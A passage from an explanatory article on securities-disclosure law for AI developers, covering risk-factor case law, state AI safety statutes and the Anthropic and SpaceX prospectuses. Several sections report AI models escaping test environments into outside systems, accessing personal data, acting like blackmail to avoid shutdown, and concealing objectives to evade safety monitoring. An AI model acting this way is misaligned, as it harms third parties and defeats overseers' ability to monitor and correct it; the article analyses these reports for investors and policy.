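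The act does not require a company to update a forecast. If a developer predicts in February that its next model will be ready by summer, then finds in March that the model can design pathogens, the safe harbor does not require it to correct the prediction. Other rules might still require it to disclose the finding in its next report.

### What newly listed companies use instead

Anthropic and SpaceX could not use the safe harbor for their offerings. Congress excluded statements made "in connection with an initial public offering", presumably because investors have little history to check a new company's forecasts against. The law professor Amanda Rose criticized this exclusion in a comment to the SEC on proposed rules for mergers with blank-check companies. Rose wrote that in practice it prevents nearly all public disclosure of management's projections in IPOs, which leaves reasonable investors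 worse off. An AI developer might, for example, leave out when management expects dangerous capabilities to arrive and how much the safeguards will cost.

The exclusion is temporary. Once a listed company is filing regular reports, the safe harbor covers its later forecasts, but the statute does not define how long a statement remains connected to the offering.

For the prospectus itself, companies rely mainly on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. Judges reasoned that investors read a document as a whole, so a forecast surrounded by specific warnings may not mislead anyone. The best-known example is a 1993 Third Circuit decision about Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In the prospectus for $675 million of bonds, the casino's management wrote that it believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. The casino went bankrupt and bondholders sued. The court ruled against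 them because management had also warned in detail in the same prospectus that the casino had no operating history and might not earn enough. The court added that a blanket statement that the investment was risky would ordinarily not have been enough.

According to the law firm Venable's compliance guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a company that relies on the bespeaks caution doctrine must generally include sufficient cautionary language and must not intend to deceive investors. The exact standard varies between appeals courts, but language that satisfies the 1995 act will almost certainly satisfy the doctrine too. Private companies can also use the doctrine, so it can help a developer that is still raising venture capital.

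The doctrine protects a company less than the safe harbor does when management knows that a forecast is false. A New York judge explained in 1996 that someone who warns a hiking companion that there might be a ditch ahead deserves no protection if he knows that the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

Newly listed companies have one other defense, SEC Rule 175, which dates from 1979 and protects forecasts in filed documents if management made them in good faith and with a reasonable basis. But deciding whether a forecast had a reasonable basis often requires evidence, whereas a judge can read a warning at the start of the case.

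### Warning of something that has already happened

In *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), the Ninth Circuit considered a claim that a risk warning was itself misleading. According to the complaint, Google discovered in 2018 that a bug in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data for three years. Senior executives received an internal memo about the bug and the consequences of disclosing it. Google fixed the bug but did not disclose it. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in April and July that there had been "no material changes" to its risk factors, which included a warning that privacy concerns could damage its reputation and results. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug in October, and Alphabet's shares fell by about $76 over three days.

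Rhode Island, suing on behalf of its public employees' pension fund, argued that the quarterly reports were misleading. A lower court dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit revived the claims over the two quarterly reports, along with a claim that executives had schemed to conceal the problem, but it upheld the dismissal of claims over ten other statements. It held that a warning that something "could" or "may" occur can mislead a reasonable investor if the company knows that it already has. Alphabet objected that it had fixed the bug, that no financial or medical data had leaked, and that its revenue had grown anyway. The court rejected these arguments, reasoning that a three-year failure suggested serious problems with Google's security controls and that fixing the bug did not restore the trust on which its business depended. At this stage the court had to assume that the complaint's allegations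 were true, and no trial tested them. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

The exact wording mattered. On two earnings calls, Alphabet's head of investor relations had referred listeners to the same risk factors without assuring them that nothing had changed, and the court found nothing misleading in that. The court also distinguished an earlier case that Tesla had won, because Tesla had warned of production problems while acknowledging that it was already having some.

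The Ninth Circuit went further two years later in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders could gain improper access to user data. Shareholders alleged that Facebook had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already done so. A dissenting judge pointed out that Facebook had never claimed to be free of breaches, and that shareholders had not shown that it knew of any damage to its business when it filed the report. The majority answered that Facebook had presented the danger as purely hypothetical, which could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow.

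The dissent has a point that few investors would read "our systems could be hacked" as a claim that nobody has ever hacked them. If companies respond to the ruling by listing every past mishap, filings will get longer without becoming more useful. But the materiality requirement limits this problem, since companies need only disclose events that investors would care about.

Facebook took the case to the Supreme Court. Its petition, quoted on the docket page for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), described a three-way split among the appeals courts:

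| Appeals court | Must a risk factor disclose that the risk has already come true? |
|---|---|
| Sixth Circuit | No |
| First, Second, Third, Fifth, Tenth and D.C. Circuits | Yes, if the company knows that the event will harm its business |
| Ninth Circuit | Yes, even if the company knows of no threat to its business |

Facebook had an interest in making the Ninth Circuit look isolated, and the split between the circuits is less clear than it suggested. The Sixth Circuit's decision, which concerned KFC's owner and contaminated chicken in China, was unpublished, so later judges need not follow it. The U.S. Supreme Court heard arguments in Facebook's case but dismissed it on November 22, 2024, saying in one sentence that it should not have agreed to hear it. The Ninth Circuit's rule therefore still applies in California, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta have their headquarters. SpaceX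 is based in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit, though investors have some choice over where to sue.

In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued another ruling in the case, *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*. Facebook had argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through risk factors "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". The judge rejected this argument, reasoning that companies file annual and quarterly reports to inform the market, so false statements in them misinform it. The claims based on the risk factors could go ahead. An AI developer whose executives privately regard its catastrophe warnings as legal boilerplate therefore can't count on a judge to read them that way.

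### One incident, two warnings

Imagine that a developer's model breaks out of its test environment in March and enters another company's computers. Engineers shut it down after six hours and fix the flaw. They inform the other company, but the public hears nothing. In its next quarterly report, the developer could write:

> Our models may act in ways we do not intend, including by accessing computer systems without authorization. Any such incident could harm our reputation, expose us to lawsuits and reduce our revenue.

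Or it could write:

> In March, during internal testing, one of our models gained access to another company's computer systems without authorization. We shut it down within six hours and fixed the flaw that let it leave the test environment. We have found no lasting damage, but our review is not complete. Similar or more serious incidents could happen, and could harm our reputation, expose us to lawsuits and reduce our revenue.

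A court in the Ninth Circuit would probably let investors sue over the hypothetical version if executives knew about the incident. The quick repair and the lack of damage would not settle the matter, because Alphabet and Facebook lost with similar arguments. The developer would have a stronger argument that the incident was immaterial, since models often misbehave in tests and no company could report every case. But this model got into a stranger's computers, and customers pay the developer for systems the developer can control, so a judge would probably leave the question of materiality for trial.

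If Facebook's description is right, most other circuits would also require investors to show that the developer knew the incident would harm its business. An email predicting that large customers would leave might be enough. In the Sixth Circuit, the developer would have a good chance of getting the case dismissed.

The factual version resembles Tesla's disclosure, and investors could not claim that it presented the incident as a mere possibility. But if the model had actually been loose for six days, the statement would be false, and cautionary language about the future would not protect it. The disclosure might also lower the share price on the day it came out, and the company whose computers the model entered could use it as evidence in a lawsuit.

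After the *Alphabet* ruling, Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* suggested that companies consider a disclaimer stating that describing a risk does not imply it has never materialized. This may help with incidents that seemed too small to mention, but it is doubtful protection for a serious one, because the reader still learns nothing about what happened and a judge could dismiss the disclaimer as boilerplate. Mondaq also made a safer suggestion, that a company should not report "no material changes" to its risk factors after one of the risks has come true.

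A warning that presents the incident as hypothetical would be even riskier for the company in a prospectus, because buyers suing under Section 11 would not have to prove that executives knew about the incident.

### "We believe the risk is low"

Developers often describe danger in the form of an opinion. The Supreme Court explained when an opinion in a registration statement can make a company liable in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion such as "we believe the risk is low" can still create liability in three situations:

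- Management does not actually believe it. A chief executive may have told the board that the risk is high.
- The sentence contains a false fact. "We believe the risk is low because we monitor all internal use of our models" is untrue if the company monitors only half of it.
- The company leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion, and this misleads investors. They would expect an opinion about catastrophic risk to rest on serious testing, so the company may be liable if it did no tests, or if its own testers reached the opposite conclusion and it did not mention this.

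The Court limited the last of these because opinions often rest on conflicting evidence. It imagined a company that calls a practice legal after six senior lawyers have approved it and one junior lawyer has expressed doubts. Leaving out those doubts would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer proved right.

The Second Circuit applied this reasoning to a scientific dispute in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016). Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration had repeatedly criticized the design of Sanofi's trials of a multiple sclerosis drug. Sanofi expressed optimism about approval without disclosing the criticism. When the agency at first rejected the drug, securities tied to its success lost most of their value. The court ruled for Sanofi because sophisticated investors know that companies and regulators discuss such problems throughout the approval process, and the criticism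 did not contradict Sanofi's optimism. An AI developer that disagrees with an evaluator about the design of a safety test could make much the same argument.

### Why vague promises are usually safe

Some statements are too vague to test. In the *Alphabet* case, executives told investors and senators that Google had a "very robust and strong privacy program" and took "great pains" to give people control over their data, while allegedly concealing the Google+ bug. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims based on these statements because it considered the statements puffery. It explained that investors know how to discount executives' optimism, and that a vague statement misleads them only if it concretely describes facts that differ from the real ones.

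Courts have begun to apply the same distinction to statements about AI. Upstart, a lending company, called its AI model a "fairly magical thing" and said the model had a significant advantage over traditional credit scores. A federal court in Ohio treated the first statement as loose optimism but let investors sue over the second because they could check whether the advantage existed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025). By this standard, "we develop AI responsibly" is probably puffery, while "we test every model for its ability to help build biological weapons before we release it" is a claim investors can verify.

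Under the puffery doctrine, a developer takes less legal risk by making a vague safety promise than a specific one, even though the specific promise is far more useful to investors. Repeating a promise can weaken the puffery defense, as BHP found after the Fundão dam collapse, but a careful company can avoid repeating itself. State legislatures have partly addressed this problem by requiring developers to be specific.

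### State safety documents as evidence

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). They must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a model. Developers must give state officials confidential summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents to them within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

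California's SB 53 already imposes similar duties, with a 15-day limit for most incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit could be particularly awkward for a developer because it would put an outsider's view of the developer's safeguards beside the developer's own.

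California and New York leave enforcement to state officials, so shareholders cannot sue under those laws. But they can use the documents as evidence of securities fraud. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, find a precedent in a case about Cruise, the self-driving car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, without mentioning the dragging, but it had to tell regulators what really happened. In March 2025 a federal judge compared the two accounts and allowed key claims to proceed.

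The Cruise case also depended on the words executives used. They had called the cars both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". The judge dismissed the claims about "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. But "Level 4" has a technical definition in an industry standard, so investors could test whether the cars met it. State laws now give AI developers similar definitions. If a company writes in its annual report that it has had no "critical safety incidents", investors can check the claim against the statutory definition.

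Pao and colleagues advise companies to watch for words like "all" and "every". For example, a developer's incident reporting may cover one family of models, while its chief executive tells investors that the reporting covers every system built on those models. Pao and colleagues also recommend plain, nontechnical language, which is harder to compare with a legal definition. This is reasonable advice for a defendant, but if many developers follow it, investors will get vaguer filings just as the state documents become more precise, and anyone who wants to understand the risk will have to read both.

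A published framework is partly a set of promises, such as "we will not release a model at this danger level without these safeguards". Such a promise is a plan, so a listed developer could try to bring it within the 1995 safe harbor. The developer would have a stronger claim if it labeled the promise as forward-looking in the framework and explained what might prevent the company from keeping it. Without such language, the developer would still win unless investors proved that an executive knew the promise was false. The safe harbor does not cover a statement that the company *has followed* its framework.

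Investors will have more difficulty using the confidential documents, because the 1995 act generally prevents them from demanding a company's internal records until a judge has refused to dismiss the case. They may need those records to avoid dismissal. In the Cruise case, the full account had already become public after California suspended the company's permit. Shareholders of an AI developer may have to wait for a similar official action or a leak.

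### When outside experts or staff disagree

Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that judgment in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, six days before Anthropic's prospectus. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

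If a filing said only "we believe the risk is low", METR's review would probably not make that statement misleading. METR also concluded that the risk was low, and buyers could read its criticisms before the shares went on sale. Under *Omnicare*, a company may also hold an opinion that an outside expert considers poorly supported, as long as the company's description of the basis for that opinion isn't misleading.

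The case would be much harder to decide if the filing gave a reason. If it said, "We believe the risk is low because our monitoring is effective," the withheld examples would be important, since the company knew about them and investors did not. The reason also affects what the shares are worth. If models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, the risk will grow as the company makes them more capable.

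Disagreement inside the company raises a different problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, personally estimates the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Hubinger is much more senior than the doubting lawyer in *Omnicare*, so a judge would take a conflict between Hubinger and a filing more seriously. But the estimate conflicts little with Anthropic's prospectus, which warned of existential risk. The estimate looks a decade ahead, and Hubinger considers current models low-risk. Anthropic's chief executive had also published a similar or higher number. A company whose safety researchers held such views would be in trouble if it called extinction implausible and said that they agreed.

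A private objection could do a company more damage than a public one. Suppose a senior researcher tells executives that a model is unsafe, and the company then writes in its annual report that it believes the model is safe. The objection would weaken the basis for that opinion and help investors prove what executives knew, as Rule 10b-5 requires. It might not be enough if several equally qualified colleagues had disagreed with it after careful work. It would matter more if the researcher had run the only relevant test.

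Connecticut's SB 5 could make this kind of evidence more common. It requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of all anonymized internal reports of catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues expect that if a catastrophe caused the share price to fall, plaintiffs could use these summaries to argue that the company knew its public description of the risk was false.

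### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee who thinks a filing is misleading can report it to the SEC. Rule 21F-17 bars anyone, including a private company, from impeding such a report, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. If the tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can pay the employee between 10% and 30% of the money it collects.

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements made employees waive their right to whistleblower payments and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' rights to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint. A violation would have shown only that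 OpenAI discouraged reports, not that it misled investors about the danger of its models.

The SEC's whistleblower program covers possible violations of securities law, so an engineer who considers a model dangerous but knows of no misleading statement to investors has little to report to the agency. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

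## What AI companies have told investors

Most companies that warn investors about AI are banks, drug makers, property firms and others that do not develop AI but expect it to affect their business. Their filings show what an ordinary AI warning looks like. Two large studies have counted these warnings.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024. The 2024 share was about seven times as high as in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. These passages averaged 2.7 sentences per company in 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of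 their business, which suggests that many of them were probably worried about AI made or used by others.

The researchers checked 385 of their keyword matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI. They did not estimate how many mentions their keywords missed, so the true share may be somewhat higher. They also read 495 AI-related sentences from 50 companies and discarded 51 that described no risk, such as headings and remarks like "we use AI". The rest dealt mostly with legal and competitive risks, though some covered cyberattacks, fraud and technical failures. Many passages were generic or omitted what the company was doing about the risk.

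Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, tried to measure how generic such warnings are. They used a language model to classify the AI-related passages in 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 listed companies in the UK, where annual reports follow different rules from the American 10-K. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports counted as substantive, which required a passage to describe a specific mechanism and give concrete measures or targets. Jaworski and Sutton's example is a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with EU law by a stated date. Their example of boilerplate is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business".

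The 4.3% probably understates how many reports contain something useful. Each report received the most common rating among its passages, so one detailed passage among three vague ones did not count. In a test on 474 passages, the language model found nearly all of the risks that a human reader had marked, but nearly a fifth of the passages it flagged were not risks. The researchers used only one human reader and rechecked only the labels on which the reader and the model disagreed, which tends to make the model look more accurate than it is.

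Accounts of specific harms that AI had already caused were the rarest, appearing in only seven of the 9,821 reports.

Neither study counted warnings of catastrophe. Jaworski and Sutton sorted risks into ten categories, none of them for mass harm. When they let the model label 96 passages freely, every theme it produced fitted one of the ten. This suggests that ordinary companies seldom warn of catastrophe, though a sample of 96 could easily miss a rare warning. A warning can also be substantive in their sense without concerning a serious danger. The £5 million example is about the cost of compliance, and a sentence saying that AI might kill everyone would score lower if it gave no mechanism or safeguard.

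### Two prospectuses

SpaceX made its registration statement public on May 20, 2026, about three months after acquiring xAI, and Anthropic published its own on October 26. The same disclosure rules applied to both companies, but their documents were very different. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus and 38 in SpaceX's, which had more than 250 pages. Mills reported that Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

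The length of a risk section is a poor measure of how candid a company is. Much of Anthropic's covers ordinary matters such as keeping staff and paying for computing power, and Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, described such documents as mostly repetitious boilerplate. The order of the risks is more informative, since companies generally put the most important first. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first risk factor is about delays to Starship, its new rocket, and the second about launch licenses.

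### Misuse

SpaceX's most widely reported warning about misuse concerned sexual images. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has modes with looser limits than the standard version, including one called "Spicy". SpaceX told investors that these modes created "heightened risks" and that Grok might generate explicit or nonconsensual images, according to *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026). Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* reports that the company had reserved roughly $530 million for probable litigation losses, partly because of complaints that Grok had already produced such images.

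Guidelight AI Standards and other nonprofits objected to what SpaceX had left out. In a letter to investors they charged that its 277-page prospectus said almost nothing about bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. (SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, made a separate complaint about SpaceX's accounting.)

SpaceX named the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the regulatory risks to xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). This touched on catastrophic risk indirectly, because all three laws deal partly with catastrophic harm. But investors cannot learn from a warning about the cost of complying with a law whether Grok could help someone make a pathogen. xAI had already covered malicious use and loss of control in a risk management framework it published in 2025.

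SpaceX would have trouble arguing that a disaster involving its AI models was immaterial, because most of its capital spending goes to AI. SpaceX's filing puts AI's share at 61% in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026. In 2023, when the share was about a tenth, SpaceX would have had a good argument that investors cared more about its rockets and satellites.

Anthropic was much more direct. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and that it expected the same of future models. It said its safeguards against misuse were incomplete and had not always worked. In other passages that Nolan quotes, Anthropic said that criminals had already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks and warned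 that misuse in biology could do even greater harm.

The sentence on weapons is valuable to investors because it describes models that already exist. Investors can compare it with the company's published test results and sue if it turns out to be false. It does not include an estimate of how much the assistance would raise the chance of an attack, which investors would need to estimate the cost.

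### Loss of control

The best-known phrase in Anthropic's prospectus, "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", comes from a heavily qualified sentence, which ABC News prints in full. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that "sufficiently advanced" AI systems could pose such risks if companies did not develop and operate them with appropriate safeguards. Taken literally, this would be true even if Anthropic's managers thought the danger was negligible, because it reports other people's concerns, applies to systems more advanced than some unstated level, and depends on someone neglecting safeguards.

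Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it played down the danger "quite a lot". That is a fair criticism of the sentence on existential risk. But the sentence's condition about safeguards is less reassuring because Anthropic also admitted that its own safeguards are incomplete. The company warned directly that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale" because of misalignment or self-preserving behavior.

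The passages on how control might fail are more useful to investors. As Nolan reports, Anthropic disclosed that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment, or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes related warnings that such flaws could compound from one version of Claude to the next, and that the company might notice a sharp acceleration in its progress only after it had happened.

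Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Investors should care because passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if models can hide their behavior. Suppose that one new model in 20 is dangerous, that safe models always pass the developer's tests, and that the tests catch nine dangerous models out of ten. A model that passes then has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. If models learn to hide their behavior and the tests catch only five in ten, that chance rises to about 2.6%, even though the share of new models that are dangerous hasn't changed.

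Ortutay quotes another passage in which Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving *any* frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. If so, xAI's safety practices are also a risk to Anthropic's shareholders, who have to learn about those practices from SpaceX. When one developer discloses little, investors in all the others are therefore less informed too.

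### Past incidents

Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, according to Mills, a model changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic also acknowledged that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail, sometimes to avoid being shut down. Almost none of the British companies reported past events of this kind. By describing them as facts, Anthropic avoids the trouble that Alphabet and Facebook had with hypothetical warnings.

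Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models in the four cases pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic would have found such evidence, and the company warns in the same prospectus that models are getting better at hiding their objectives.

SpaceX took a broader precaution. At the start of its risk factors, it wrote that any past events it mentioned were only examples, and that investors should not infer from them whether other risks had already materialized. This resembles the disclaimer Mondaq suggested after the *Alphabet* ruling and has the same weakness. SpaceX was more specific about its rockets, acknowledging that delays in the Starship program "have in the past occurred". It also described the entire risk section as its "beliefs and opinions", perhaps hoping that courts would apply the more lenient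 test for opinions.

### Insurance

Anthropic warned that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the losses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers might also lack the expertise. Even an insurer with enough money to pay a very large claim can be unable to set a premium, because there has been no AI catastrophe to base a cost estimate on. Insurers also rely on spreading risk across customers who are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time, but a single flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers in one day.

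Anthropic's insurance did not cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement in full, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic could easily afford the rest, since Mowshowitz calculates that it had about $131 billion on hand. But Sellers also reports that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate another party for certain losses with no upper limit. An indemnity moves part of the cost of an accident from customers to the developer's shareholders. If a model's failure cost indemnified customers $200 billion and the indemnity covered that kind of failure, Anthropic would owe more than all of its cash.

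US law requires companies that launch rockets, such as SpaceX, to insure against harm to the public up to an amount that regulators set. It also provides for the government to pay claims above that amount, up to a limit. AI developers do not appear to have any such arrangement. Victims of an AI catastrophe would depend on the developer's insurance and assets, and shareholders could lose their entire investment before the claims were paid in full.

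### Safety and growth

Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also warned that extra safety testing could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. These warnings describe a conflict of interest, because Anthropic may lose customers to a rival if it tests a model for longer, but may release a model that causes the disaster it has warned about if it tests for less time.

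Anthropic's computing commitments make it expensive to delay a model for safety reasons. Mills puts these commitments at $750 billion, and some of the agreements require minimum payments whether or not customers want the computing power. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so the commitments equal about 11 years of revenue at that rate. The company expects its revenue to grow rapidly, but it would still owe money under these agreements if it held back a model.

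Mowshowitz also noted that the core of the business plan in the filing is to use AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic would support slowing development only if the whole industry did so. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. This makes sense in a document written for investors, who would bear those costs, though it would be a strange thing to hide from the public.

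SpaceX faces similar pressure and has less revenue from AI. Its AI segment lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 and spent $12.7 billion on capital investment. The company also plans to put AI computing in orbit, on a network that could include up to a million satellites. Investors now know how much each company has staked on moving quickly, though this does not show that either neglects safety.

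### Who controls the company

If safety and profit conflict, the outcome will depend on who runs the company. Anthropic's governance structure is much more elaborate than SpaceX's. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must weigh that purpose, profit, and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's seven founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the Trust's shares nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits.

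The Trust is less independent than this suggests. Mowshowitz found that the founders can overrule it if the employees join them, and judged that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Shareholders therefore risk the Trust appointing directors who sacrifice profits for safety, or the founders and employees overruling the Trust and putting growth first. Outside shareholders have little power to prevent either.

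Elon Musk was due to hold about 82.4% of the votes at SpaceX after the offering, enough to elect the entire board. The cover of SpaceX's prospectus describes no public purpose or trust like Anthropic's, so an investor concerned about Grok's safety has to rely mainly on Musk's judgment, regulators and the courts.

Investors disagree about whether Anthropic's arrangements should reassure them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the shares. By contrast, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension investments, asked the company in October to delay its listing until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Insurance Journal's *NYC Comptroller Levine Urges Anthropic to Pause US IPO* (2026).

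### OpenAI's warnings to private investors

Years before either company went public, OpenAI warned its investors about what might follow if it succeeded. Under its former structure, in which a nonprofit controlled a company with capped profits, it advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It said that it might be difficult to know what role money would play once artificial general intelligence existed. It also told them that its duty to its mission took precedence over profit, and that it might never make a profit.

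This warning differs from Anthropic's because the danger to investors does not require an accident. If AI made money much less important, shareholders could own a very successful company and have little use for the returns. Investors still put billions of dollars into OpenAI. Venture investors expect most of their investments to fail and care mainly about the few that succeed enormously, so a warning that success might transform the world economy may not have discouraged them.

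In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in which investors hold ordinary shares, so the old warnings do not show what a prospectus would contain. In June 2026 Axios wrote that OpenAI would likely publish its registration statement before Anthropic set its offer price. Lawyers at Cooley and Wachtell were working on the listing in September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). By early December OpenAI did not appear to have published a prospectus.

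### Why a company would warn of catastrophe

One explanation for these disclosures is that lawyers wanted legal protection. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Some of Anthropic's wording also seems to have been chosen with the law in mind. For example, it wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which discloses the past failure along with the future risk, as courts in California expect.

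Legal caution does not explain why SpaceX wrote so differently, because it had equally experienced lawyers and buyers of its shares have the same right to sue over the prospectus. Both companies also had chief executives who talked about extinction. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and in 2024 he put the chance at around 10% or 20%. The law evidently left both companies a good deal of choice, and their managers chose differently. But this comparison covers only two companies, and other differences between them, such as SpaceX's large rocket business, could also explain some of the gap.

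A warning can also create legal risk, because victims could cite it as evidence that the company had foreseen the harm. Lucas (2026), in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, predicts that the phrase about existential risk will appear in litigation. After a real catastrophe, victims' claims could be far larger than shareholders', so the passage might cost Anthropic more than it saves. The effect is probably small, though, because Anthropic's leaders had already said much the same in public, and victims could quote those statements instead.

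Another possibility is that Anthropic believes its warning. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to The State of AI. Few employees would write that about their employer weeks before its IPO unless they believed it. But the sentence in the prospectus is much milder than Hubinger's, and if sincerity alone had shaped the document, it would have been at least as blunt. More likely, people who believed in the danger wrote about it in a form that lawyers and bankers would accept.

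Some critics doubt that the company's leaders act on the belief. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argues that Anthropic does not behave sensibly by its leaders' own worldview. So8res also criticizes Amodei for changing the subject when Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. These are serious criticisms of the company's conduct, but weak evidence that the belief is false or feigned. Someone can think a technology is terribly dangerous and still build it because they believe less careful people would otherwise build it first. So8res acknowledges that leaders of AI companies give this reason, and thinks it obliges them to do far more to change the situation.

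The most cynical explanation is that the warning is an advertisement, because a product that could end civilization must be very powerful. In the same prospectus, Anthropic predicted that AI would change the economy more than industrialization, electricity or the internet had. Ortutay observed that AI's combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways the company's main selling point. The State of AI argued that existential risk had for years been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, because it set the company's products apart.

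This explanation accounts for the grand phrases better than the details. A company trying to impress investors would gain little by telling them that its insurance had fallen short, that it had promised unlimited compensation, or that it might become worse at measuring whether its models were safe. Business customers want systems they can control, so an account of models entering other people's computers is unlikely to attract many of them.

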